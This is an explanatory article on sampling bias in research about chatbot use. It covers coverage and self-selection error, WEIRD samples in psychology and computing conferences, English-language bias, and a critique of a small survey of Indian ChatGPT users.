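# Sampling bias in research on how people use AI chatbots across countries

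## How a sample can misdescribe chatbot users

Sampling bias is a systematic error that arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter a study. In research on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, it affects estimates of how many people use them, for what purposes and in which languages. Researchers seldom have a list of the people they want to describe, so they survey whoever they can reach or analyse conversations that users or companies have kept. English speakers, city dwellers, professionals and people who answer surveys for pay are easy to reach, and several of these groups also use chatbots more than other people do. Psychologists face a related problem because they rely on participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

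### Adults, internet users and chatbot users

A study's target population is the group its conclusion is about. Writers on chatbots often confuse three such groups: all adults in a country, adults who use the internet, and people who already use chatbots. A figure that is right for one group can be badly wrong for another.

The United States has good data on chatbot use among all adults. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% said they use chatbots and 51% said they never do. The share of users was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 and over.

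A web questionnaire reaches only people who are online, which excludes few people in rich countries but more elsewhere. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) cites World Bank figures that put internet coverage in 2021 at 90% in high-income countries and 63% worldwide.

Studies of existing users are narrower still. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 active users of AI chat tools and found that over 80% use two or more. This doesn't measure how many adults use any. It is easy to mistake a share of users for a share of adults, and the error can be large. If half of a country's adults use chatbots and half of those users ask about their health, then a quarter of adults do so, and reporting the figure as "half of people" would double the true share.

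One survey can have several target populations. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, polled 2,015 US adults in October 2026. It asked some questions of everyone, some only of people in work, some only of people who had used an AI service in the past seven days, and some only of people who met both conditions. Anyone quoting a percentage from the poll therefore has to check who answered that question.

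An adoption rate, the share of a stated population that uses a chatbot, also depends on what counts as use. SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans had used a major AI platform in the past week, as of February 2026. Pew's figure for the same month was lower, even though it covered everyone who uses chatbots at all. Weekly users cannot outnumber all users, so either the two questions measured different things or the samples differed. Both surveys drew on carefully recruited national panels, and SSRS also did Pew's fieldwork, so the wording of the questions is the more likely explanation. "AI platforms" may bring to mind more products than "AI chatbots" does.

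### From a population to a set of respondents

The sampling frame is the list or channel through which people could enter a study. Pew's chatbot survey started from the US Postal Service's address file, which by one estimate covers 90% to 98% of the population, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodology*. Pew draws households from the file at random, mails them an invitation with a small payment, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. But Awan and colleagues note that no comprehensive frame exists for chatbot users alone.

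Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves out part of the target population. For example, a web survey of chatbot use among all adults misses people who are offline, few of whom are likely to use ChatGPT. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry for survey researchers, also counts duplicates as coverage error. A person with two accounts, for instance, would appear twice in a company's list of accounts.

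In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as in Pew's random draw of addresses for its chatbot survey. Bethlehem (2009) explains in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* that researchers can use such a sample to form estimates free of systematic error and calculate how precise they are. Pew's margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

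A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to recruit, and each person's chance of selection is unknown. Awan and colleagues recruited chatbot users through Reddit forums on AI and productivity and through professional networks. Of the 171 respondents with complete background data, 79.5% used chatbots daily or almost daily, and 28% were software developers. The researchers appropriately say that they describe engaged users, not the general population.

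An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for pay. In September 2025, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 US members of one such panel, Prolific, for *Attention to Non-Adopters*, and fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. They compared this with Pew's finding that 66% of US adults had never used ChatGPT, but that figure may include people who use only another chatbot, such as Gemini. ChatGPT use has also risen since then, from 34% of adults to 44% a year later according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though Pew changed the question in between. A better comparison is the 51% of adults who used no chatbot of any kind in February 2026, which is still more than ten times the Prolific figure.

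People who answer a survey online may have been recruited offline. Of Pew's 5,119 respondents, 4,930 answered on the web, but Pew recruited them by post. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares randomly recruited panels with samples of volunteers. In summer 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three of each, with about 5,000 people in each group, and checked the answers against 28 facts known mainly from government data. After identical statistical adjustment, the volunteer samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6.

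The errors on individual questions varied widely around those averages. According to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the volunteer samples understated the share of adults who had never tried vaping by 12 points but came close on English proficiency and the 2020 presidential vote. Chatbot use was not among the 28 facts, so subtracting 5.8 points from a chatbot survey's estimate would not reliably correct it.

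### The coverage formula

When researchers sample properly from the people they can reach, the error from missing the others has an exact size:

bias = share not covered × (mean of the covered − mean of the uncovered)

If a share *u* of the population is not covered, and the mean is *C* among the covered and *U* among the uncovered, then the true mean is (1 − *u*)*C* + *uU*. A survey of the covered group yields *C*, which differs from the true mean by *u*(*C* − *U*). Bethlehem gives this formula for web surveys, where the uncovered are the people without internet access.

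An invented country makes the size of the problem visible:

| Group | Share of adults | Share of the group using chatbots | Contribution to the national rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 40% | 60% | 24 points |
| Unreachable | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| All adults | 100% | 30% | 30 points |

The survey finds that 60% of adults use chatbots, while the true rate is 30%. The formula gives the difference as 0.6 × (60 − 10) = 30 percentage points. The 60% figure would have been correct if the researchers had claimed to describe only reachable adults.

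Coverage bias is large only when many people are unreachable and they differ greatly from those who can be reached. Suppose most adults in a country are unreachable, but 45% of both groups distrust computers that give medical advice. The survey gets that figure right even though it misses most of the population. Gaia and colleagues stress that coverage bias depends on the question as well as the sampling frame, so a survey can be accurate on one question and misleading on another. Growing internet access does not necessarily remove the bias, because the people who remain offline may become less like everyone else even as their share shrinks. In one American comparison of online and offline people that Gaia and colleagues cite, 122 of 542 measures were at least twice as high in one group as in the other.

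### Self-selection and weighting

Self-selection bias arises when, among the people a survey can reach, those who agree to answer differ from those who don't. For example, the Prolific recruiting notice for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) was titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people who already knew the technology.

The size of this error depends on how strongly people's chance of taking part is related to their answer. Bethlehem expresses the error as the covariance between these two quantities (a measure of how much they rise and fall together), divided by the average chance of taking part. To use invented numbers again, if half of all adults use chatbots, and 4% of users but only 1% of non-users accept an invitation to a chatbot survey, then every 1,000 invitations bring replies from 20 users and 5 non-users. The survey's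 estimate of adoption is then 80% instead of 50%, and sending ten times as many invitations at the same acceptance rates would not change it.

For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) distributed a questionnaire in Italy through social media, mailing lists, WhatsApp, Telegram and newspapers. Of the 1,906 respondents, 1,533 (80%) had used a chatbot in the past year. The researchers used many channels to come closer to the Italian population, and they reached 373 non-users, whom many studies leave out. But the 80% is not an estimate of adoption in Italy, because graduates made up 69% of the sample and are a minority of Italian adults.

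Researchers usually try to correct a skewed sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If women are half of all adults but a quarter of the respondents to a chatbot survey, each woman's answer counts double and each man's counts two-thirds. Bethlehem explains that weighting removes the bias only if, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who did not.

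In Savoldi and colleagues' Italian sample, 85% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates used chatbots, so weighting by education cannot bring the national estimate below 71%, whatever the share of graduates in Italy. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 61% used chatbots, compared with 23% in Pew's American survey. The comparison is rough because the countries and the questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the older Italians who filled in a questionnaire about language technology were unlike most older Italians, a difference that weighting by age cannot correct.

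Probability samples have this problem too. In Pew's chatbot survey, 87% of invited panel members took part, but the response rate drops to 3% when it counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Gottfried and colleagues describe weights that correct for the losses at each stage. The 2021 comparison suggests that such corrections work fairly well for most subjects. However, all three randomly recruited panels still overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 percentage points, apparently because civically active people are also more willing to join panels. It is harder to check whether the same is true of people who like new technology, because there is no official count of chatbot users to compare with.

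### Four kinds of claim

How much sampling bias matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. One well-documented case is enough to show that a use exists, regardless of how the researcher found it. For example, a farmer might show an interviewer the conversation in which a chatbot helped identify a crop disease.

To estimate how common a use is, researchers need a stated population, a definition of use, and a sample drawn from that population in a known way. They cannot estimate a national percentage from twenty farmers in one village cooperative, or from twenty thousand on a farming app's mailing list.

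Comparing two countries reliably requires the errors in both surveys to be small or nearly equal. The invented country above has a true rate of 30% and a survey result of 60%. In a neighbouring country, the survey can reach 90% of adults. Of those adults, 32% use chatbots, compared with 12% of the rest, so the true rate is also 30% but the survey finds 32%. The surveys therefore show a 28-point gap between two countries with the same true rate. Gaia and colleagues point out that comparisons over time have the same problem, because a change in who is online can look like a change in what people do.

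A percentage alone does not show why people use chatbots or refuse to. Pew gave non-users five possible reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. These figures are sound measures of how many people endorse each reason, but they cannot reveal a motive missing from the list, such as cost. Causes are even harder to establish. Savoldi and colleagues found that training in AI was the main predictor of purposeful use, such as learning or creating content. Training may well have that effect, but people with ambitious plans for chatbots may also seek training, and a survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

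### People who do not use chatbots

A study of chatbot users, however large, cannot describe non-users, because people who have never opened a chatbot leave no conversations or accounts to study. Weighting cannot fix this, since the data contain no non-users to count more heavily. If researchers reweight users to match the whole population by age, sex and schooling, the results still describe only the users in each group.

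Zhou and colleagues studied the missing group directly by interviewing 23 people in nine US states in spring 2024. Fourteen had never used a chatbot, and nearly all the rest had used one at most ten times. In pilot sessions, the researchers had found that such people struggled to imagine what a chatbot could do for them, so they asked about tiresome and difficult tasks in daily life instead. More than half of the interviewees brought up domestic work, such as coordinating a family's schedules or looking after relatives. Others could not get through the websites of dentists and health services. Several wanted to learn to use chatbots but had found nobody to teach them.

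A follow-up survey of 230 people on Prolific found a similar pattern. Respondents who rarely or never used chatbots were over four times as likely as daily users to rank physical tasks such as cooking and cleaning among their three most important, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Daily users tended to favour writing, creative work and navigating technology. A list of needs compiled from users' conversations would probably have underrepresented housework and care.

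The study also has coverage gaps, several of which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited interviewees starting from their own communities and interviewed them only in English and by video call, which excluded anyone offline. Nineteen of the 23 interviewees were women. In the follow-up survey, 98 of the 136 "non-adopters" did use chatbots every few months, and all 136 were comfortable enough online to take paid surveys, so even this study misses the people with the least contact with chatbots.

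The interviews show that some non-users are willing to use chatbots but are held back by difficulty and lack of help. They cannot show how typical such people are, and Zhou and colleagues disclaim any such generalisation. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 29% of American non-users gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason, or about 15% of all adults. Twice as many named lack of interest, and Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The two years between the studies may explain part of the contrast, because some people who were willing in 2024 will have become users by 2026, leaving a less interested group of non-users.

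## What psychology and computing learned about WEIRD samples

Zhou and colleagues interviewed people whom most chatbot research misses, but all of them lived in the United States. That country supplies more participants to psychology and computing research than any other. Psychologists have argued since 2010 about what goes wrong when a few similar countries provide most of the evidence about people. About a decade later, computing researchers began to count who takes part in their own studies.

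### From narrow samples to claims about humanity

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of the participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Many were students. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

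A sample this narrow does no harm if the trait being studied is the same in people everywhere. Henrich and colleagues therefore collected studies that compared populations on traits that psychologists and economists had generally assumed to be universal. They left out values and personality traits, which people generally expect to vary.

One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists measured its strength in 16 societies by finding how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be before people judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer. For San foragers of the Kalahari, the figure was indistinguishable from zero. The team suggested that growing up among the squared corners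 of modern buildings trains people to see the lines as unequal.

Another example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of real money with a stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. In industrialised countries, players (mostly undergraduates) typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%. Some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Two later projects ran this and similar games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and others accepted them. Among the 15 societies compared in the second project, American adults made the second-highest average offers. Americans rejected low offers so readily that a proposer who wanted to keep as much money as possible had to offer five times as much as in 70% of the other societies.

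Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept the criticism of narrow samples but doubt that money-sharing games reveal deep differences in psychology. Players receive free money and must share it with someone they know nothing about, so they have to guess whose money it is. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt in groups, made generous offers, perhaps because they saw the money as joint property. The Tsimane of Bolivia grow food on their own and may have seen it as theirs to keep. This is a good objection to conclusions about fairness, but anyone who predicted Tsimane offers from American ones would still have been wrong, whatever the reason. Chatbot surveys face the same difficulty when people in two countries understand "using AI" differently.

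Some results held across populations. People in very different societies recognise basic facial expressions of emotion, and personality questionnaires produced the same five-factor structure in most of the 51 countries studied. Henrich and colleagues expect many more similarities to emerge. They consider it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is evidence that the trait varies little or that the sample lies near the middle of the human range, but WEIRD samples were often at the extreme of that range. They also found no reliable way to tell in advance which traits vary, since even visual perception did. Researchers therefore have to test a finding elsewhere or limit their claim to the population they sampled.

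In chatbot research, the assumptions that matter most are those researchers do not realise they are making, such as that each account belongs to one person. According to research cited in *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), women in parts of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh may find it socially unacceptable to refuse to share their phones. If several relatives use one account, the whole family's questions may appear in a company's records as those of a single user.

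The 2010 paper changed how psychologists talk about samples more than it changed whom they study. In *Keep Cognitive Psychology WEIRD*, Inzlicht writes that every editor, reviewer and funding agency now fixates on the composition of samples. But according to UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science*, the anthropologist Michael Gurven observed that over 90% of participants in studies published in the top developmental psychology journals still came from North America and Europe, even after repeated calls for change.

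### Counts at three computing conferences

*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined all 3,269 papers in the 2016 to 2020 proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. Of the 2,768 papers that studied people, only 1,076 stated the participants' country or gave enough information to infer it. Some of these papers studied people in several countries, so they contained 1,507 participant samples, of which 1,102 (73%) were Western. No samples came from 102 of the world's 195 countries.

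Later papers also give the CHI figure as 76%. Septiandri and colleagues got that number by counting the same data by paper, and found that 817 of the 1,076 papers had only Western participants. This is compatible with the other figure, which is a share of samples rather than papers.

The same team applied the method to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Only 128 of its 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 studied people whose country was clear. Of these, 108 (84%) had only Western participants, and 63% had only American ones. But many of the "participants" were records in ready-made datasets, and 90 of the papers used no other data. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, so 1,000 people in a German credit dataset were counted as 13,000. This repeated counting affects their estimate that 94% of all participants were American,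 but not the 84%, which is a share of papers.

At ICWSM, a conference on social media research, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, found a much lower share:

| Conference | Years | Papers counted | Only Western | Only non-Western | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 2016–2020 | 1,076 | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| FAccT | 2018–2022 | 128 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| ICWSM | 2018–2022 | 420 | 37% | 12% | 50% |

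ICWSM's figure is lower partly because of an assumption. In 181 of its 420 papers, the researchers did not say which countries the social media users came from. Septiandri and colleagues assigned those users to countries according to where each platform was popular, so a paper on Twitter users of unknown nationality counted as mixed. Large platforms have users in many countries, so probably none of the 181 papers counted as exclusively Western. If none did, 66% of the remaining 239 papers counted as exclusively Western, much closer to the figures for the other two conferences.

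All of these papers predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the counts do not measure how narrow the samples in chatbot research are, but they do suggest how samples become narrow. In 81% of the CHI papers, researchers studied people in a country where at least one author worked. Linxen and colleagues also found that the non-Western share of samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, partly because more studies covered several countries.

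They recommend more online studies as one way to broaden samples further, but note that these miss everyone who is offline. Online recruitment can also add countries without adding many kinds of people. In Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describes participants in online convenience samples from around the world as only superficially diverse. A chatbot survey of online panels in thirty countries may reach young, urban graduates in each one.

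### How the five letters come apart

A country can have most of the WEIRD characteristics without being Western. Of the 405 non-Western samples at CHI, 85 came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which Linxen and colleagues class as educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The definition of "Western" also varies. The psychology figure of 96% includes Israel as a Western country, but the CHI count does not.

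"Industrialised" is even harder to measure. Septiandri and colleagues measured how closely a country's over-representation in FAccT papers tracked its level of industrialisation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. They got 0.35 using economic output per person as the indicator. In the ICWSM study, they used an index of manufacturing performance instead, and FAccT's score fell to 0.01. They made the change because output per person is almost the same as income per person, which already stood for "rich", so the earlier scores had in effect counted wealth twice.

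These indicators describe countries, but the people in a study may be quite unlike their country's average. Only about a quarter of the CHI papers that studied people described education in enough detail to compare, but in those papers about 70% of participants were university students or graduates. Even in a country where people average few years of schooling, a study's participants can all be graduates, as with the Indian professionals in one chatbot study. Members of such a non-Western sample may resemble office workers in London more than farmers in their own country.

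A sample can be WEIRD without being a convenience sample. Pew's random sample of American addresses, for example, describes chatbot use in the United States well and misleads only if someone applies the result to people elsewhere. A convenience sample need not be WEIRD, and in a country that researchers have hardly studied, it may be the only evidence about chatbot use.

### Is WEIRD too crude a label?

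Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that people do not divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The second group includes most of humanity, and a single name for it obscures the differences among its members. Ghai calls on behavioural scientists to make their samples represent human diversity instead. An article from the Association for Psychological Science warns that comparisons between the two groups can mislead, because the samples are often not directly comparable and researchers pay too little attention to variation within countries. For example, if a chatbot survey compared American pensioners with Kenyan students, most of the difference in their answers might be due to age.

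Much evidence shows variation within countries, and some of it is in the 2010 paper itself. In the dictator game, a version of the ultimatum game in which the other player cannot refuse the offer, adults in Missouri gave away 47% of the money on average, compared with 32% for first-year university students. The paper also cites a review of more than 7,000 studies, in which students and other adults differed on about half of the phenomena examined. Henrich and colleagues therefore never treated Americans as uniform. They describe their contrasts between groups of societies as a way of presenting the available data, and deny that populations lie along a single scale.

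Linxen and colleagues concede that the WEIRD framework oversimplifies, and they say nothing about the class, race or sexuality of individual participants. They use it because it allows comparison with psychology. That is a fair reason to use it for counting the 102 missing countries, since the count does not assume that all Westerners are alike. It is a weaker reason to use the label to explain results. If people in two countries use chatbots differently, calling one country non-WEIRD does not show whether the cause is income, schooling, language or the price of mobile data.

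A researcher studying chatbot use who adds a sample from Lagos to one from Chicago makes the study less Western, but may have recruited software developers in both cities. To show whom the study reached, the researcher would also have to report participants' education, occupation and language, and whether they live in a city.

### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, replace the yes-or-no label with a measure of how far apart two societies are. They borrow the fixation index, or *F*ST, which biologists use to compare the genes of populations, and apply it to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For each question, the index is:

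*F*ST = variance between the groups ÷ total variance

The result ranges from 0, when both societies give the same mix of answers, to 1, when everyone within each society gives the same answer but the two societies' answers differ.

Suppose that 80% of people in one country and 40% in another say that most people can be trusted. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. With the two countries weighted equally, 60% say yes overall, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within the countries is 0.16 and 0.24, or 0.20 on average. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between them, so *F*ST is 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.17. If the shares were 62% and 58%, *F*ST would be about 0.002. Averaging *F*ST over many questions gives a single distance between the two countries.

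This measure partly answers the objection about variation within countries, because the total includes disagreement inside each country. Distances can also be measured from any society, and Muthukrishna and colleagues measured them from China as well as from the United States. But two countries equally far from the United States may be far from each other, just as two towns 100 miles from London may be.

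Cultural distance is also a poor guide to a narrow sample. India's distance from the United States is based on the answers of the Indians who took part in the World Values Survey, and software engineers in Bengaluru may be much closer to Americans. The survey's questions are about beliefs and values, so the measure also does not capture practical barriers to using a chatbot, such as not having a smartphone.

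### Why English is a separate problem

*Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022) points out that English speakers make up a large share of both cognitive scientists and the people they study. It argues that, as a result, scientists pay too much attention to features that are prominent in English and mistake habits of English speakers for properties of the human mind.

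English speakers, for example, usually describe where things are from their own point of view, as in "to the right of the flagpole", while speakers of some other languages use compass directions even for nearby objects. Henrich and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 languages in which only English, Dutch and Japanese had the speaker's viewpoint as their single preferred system.

The difference may extend beyond speech. In one experiment, people looked at an arrow on a table, turned around to face a second table and said which of two arrows there matched the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed the same way relative to themselves, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, chose the one that pointed in the same compass direction. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results, but Japanese groups with English and Dutch, so the linguistic divide is not between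 Western and non-Western languages.

Researchers can therefore reduce a sample's bias toward Western countries without reducing its bias toward English speakers, or the reverse. If they replace Americans with Germans who answer in German, the sample depends less on English but is still WEIRD. If they recruit English speakers in Nigeria, the sample is no longer Western but is still limited to people who know English. In many countries where English is a second language, those people also tend to have more schooling and better-paid jobs than the people a questionnaire in English excludes.

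Language models tend to perform worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. Someone who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore get better answers than a neighbour who writes in Hausa, and may use it more often as a result. A survey of English speakers would then overstate how useful people in their country find chatbots, even if its sample matched the population by age, sex and income.

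### Bias in samples and bias in models

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined a different kind of bias by comparing the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how closely the answers matched. The distances also come from the World Values Survey, so the result essentially means that GPT answered much as Americans do. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since 2023, so the exact figure may not apply to current models.

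This finding concerns a model's output, whereas sampling bias concerns which people researchers study. No users took part in the test, so a perfect random sample of the world's chatbot users would not change the −0.70. Researchers could also continue to survey only professionals in large cities even if a chatbot accurately reflected the values of every country.

The two can still affect each other. If a chatbot's advice on marriage or money suits Americans better than Egyptians, some Egyptians may stop asking for it. A survey that found less such use in Egypt would then be recording a real difference, and weighting it away would be a mistake. Researchers risk the opposite mistake when they ask a language model to answer a questionnaire in place of people who are hard to reach. The countries where recruitment is hardest are often culturally distant from the United States, and the answers of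 the model in *Which Humans?* matched people in such countries least well.

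## Forty English-speaking professionals in Indian cities

Researchers who recruit outside the West can still end up with a narrow sample. In *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025), an independent researcher in Mumbai, analyses 238 prompts (the messages people type to a chatbot) from 40 ChatGPT users in India. Khona acknowledges that few kinds of people took part, and describes the recruitment in enough detail to show how it may have shaped the results.

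### What Khona asked and found

In August 2025, Khona circulated an anonymous Google form through LinkedIn and WhatsApp. The form asked people for their age bracket and city, what they mainly used ChatGPT for and how often, and invited comments on how Indians use it. It also asked them to paste their last five prompts exactly as typed, including spelling mistakes.

Pasted prompts show what people typed, whereas an ordinary survey relies on people remembering what they use a chatbot for, and they often misremember. The professionals had also presumably written most of these prompts before they knew that a researcher would read them. But they still chose what to share, and could leave out recent prompts about an illness or a family quarrel.

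The 40 respondents lived in at least 15 cities, though 22 lived in Mumbai, Bangalore or Delhi. Thirty-one were 35 or younger, and none was over 55. Thirty-four (85%) used ChatGPT daily, and 17 (42.5%) named work as their main use. Of the 39 who supplied usable prompts, 32 had asked about more than one area of life, such as work and health. Every prompt was in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Prompts averaged about 1,080 characters, or roughly 200 words.

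Khona concludes that ChatGPT has grown from an experiment into essential infrastructure for these people. However, respondents filled in the form only once, so their answers cannot show growth, and some may have used ChatGPT daily from their first week.

Khona rightly warns that the sample probably leaves out rural users, people on lower incomes and those who don't speak English, and that keen users may have been more likely to volunteer. Khona adds that these professionals may resemble professionals in rich countries more than they resemble other Indians, and calls for studies of at least 200 people across languages, incomes and regions.

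### How recruitment could shape the answers

Recruiting through LinkedIn probably increased the share of participants who use ChatGPT mainly for work. According to NapoleonCat's *Linkedin users in India* (2026), the site had about 170 million Indian users in August 2025, or 11.4% of the population. When membership was about 100 million, Business Standard reported that more members worked in software and IT than in any other industry, followed by manufacturing and corporate services. Someone who uses ChatGPT mostly for recipes or help with a child's homework, and has no career to promote, is much less likely to see an invitation there.

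The respondents' ages had a similar effect. Of the eight aged 18 to 25, two used ChatGPT mainly for work, compared with 15 of the 32 older respondents. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of ChatGPT messages in India, but only a fifth of Khona's respondents were 18 to 25. If half had been that young, and the answers within each age group had stayed in the same proportions, the share using ChatGPT mainly for work would have been 36%. Eight people are too few for a reliable correction, and OpenAI counted messages, not people. Still, the sample seems to misrepresent current ChatGPT users in India as well as Indians in general.

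The 42.5% is also easy to overinterpret, because someone who sends 40% of their prompts for work, 30% for study and 30% about health would probably name work as their main use, even though most of their prompts are about other things. The figure is therefore compatible with OpenAI's estimate that about 35% of Indian messages are work-related. It is also compatible with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's finding, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, that Indian users recruited on a crowdworking site had mostly personal conversations.

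Recruiting through WhatsApp does not necessarily make up for LinkedIn's narrowness. Indians of all classes use WhatsApp, but an invitation there travels from one contact to the next, so it tends to stay among people like the sender. Khona does not say how many respondents came through each channel or how many people saw the invitation, so readers cannot compare the two groups or calculate a response rate. Sharma, Nandy and colleagues (2026) also circulated a Google form on WhatsApp and LinkedIn for their study of Indian students, *Datasheets for Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage on Academic Dishonesty*.

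The instructions on Khona's form were in English, which largely explains the language of the prompts. Newslaundry (2023) reports that in the 2011 census, just over 10% of Indians said they could speak some English. In another survey it cites, 41% of the rich could speak English, compared with less than 2% of the poor. A person who writes to ChatGPT in Tamil and cannot read English could not have completed the form. Khona lists the dominance of English among the ways in which these users differ from global patterns. English may well dominate ChatGPT use in India, but the recruitment made almost any other result impossible.

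Relying on volunteers probably raised the share of daily users in the sample. A daily user can find five recent prompts in a minute, while someone who opens ChatGPT once a month has to search through half a year of conversations and may doubt that a researcher would be interested. Recruiting offline does not fully solve this problem. Rutgers University's *Generative AI Adoption Tracker* (2026) includes about 600 rural Indians recruited offline, and its notes still describe the resulting estimates as upper bounds, partly because of self-selection.

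### Random error and bias

A sample of 40 is small, so chance alone could have moved the results a good deal. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The interval is about 71% to 93% for the share who were daily users (34 of 40) and about 29% to 58% for the share who used ChatGPT mainly for work (17 of 40).

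These intervals assume that Khona drew the 40 people at random from some larger group. They measure how much the result might change if a different 40 people from that group had answered, but not the effect of leaving out people who had no chance of answering. If Khona had recruited 4,000 people in the same way and 85% of them used ChatGPT daily, the interval would narrow to between 84% and 86%, but the sample would still contain hardly any farmers or domestic workers.

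For comparisons within the sample, chance is the more pressing problem. The share using ChatGPT mainly for work was higher in each older group, at 25% for ages 18 to 25, 43.5% for 26 to 35 and 57% for 36 to 45. But the first figure is two people out of eight (interval about 7% to 59%), and the last is four out of seven (about 25% to 84%). One more young respondent naming work would have raised the first figure to 37.5%. Khona says the groups are too small for statistical conclusions.

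Chance could also have affected the finding about language. The 238 prompts came from 39 people, and someone who writes one prompt in English will probably write the next in English too, so the prompts are not independent evidence. Even if Khona had drawn the 39 at random from all ChatGPT users in India, and none had pasted a prompt in another language, up to about 7% of users could still have had such a prompt among their latest few. Treating every prompt as a separate person would wrongly reduce that limit to about 1%.

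### Comparing 85% with 28%

Khona twice contrasts the 85% who use ChatGPT daily with the 28% of employed Americans who use it for work. The 28% figure comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which asked a random sample of Americans in February and March 2025 whether they had ever used ChatGPT for tasks at work.

The two percentages have different denominators. All of Khona's respondents used ChatGPT, whereas Pew's 28% is a share of all employed adults, including those who had never used ChatGPT and the 15% who were not asked the question, nearly all because they had heard nothing about it. The questions also differ. Daily use can be for any purpose, including recipes, while the 28% includes anyone who had used ChatGPT for work even once, such as to write a single email in 2023.

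Newer figures from Pew Research Center (2026) show how much depends on these choices:

| Who was asked | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ChatGPT users in Indian cities, August 2025 | Uses ChatGPT daily | 85% |
| US chatbot users, February 2026 | Uses a chatbot at least about once a day | 49% |
| All US adults, February 2026 | Uses a chatbot at least about once a day | 24% |
| Employed US chatbot users, February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for work | 63% |
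| All employed US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for work | 38% |
| All employed US adults, early 2025 | Has ever used ChatGPT for work | 28% |

Leaving out people who don't use chatbots raises the American figure for work use from 38% to 63%. The American figure most comparable to Khona's 85% is the 49% of chatbot users who use one daily. Counting only users reduces the gap from 57 points to 36.

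The remaining 36 points do not measure the difference between India and the United States, because Pew's sample includes pensioners and people without degrees. Education makes a large difference even within one country. In Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, 45% of employed Americans with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 17% of those with no more than a high school education. If Pew had recruited only people with postgraduate degrees, its headline figure would have been 45% instead of 28%. A fair comparison would need either American professionals recruited through LinkedIn or a random sample of Indian users.

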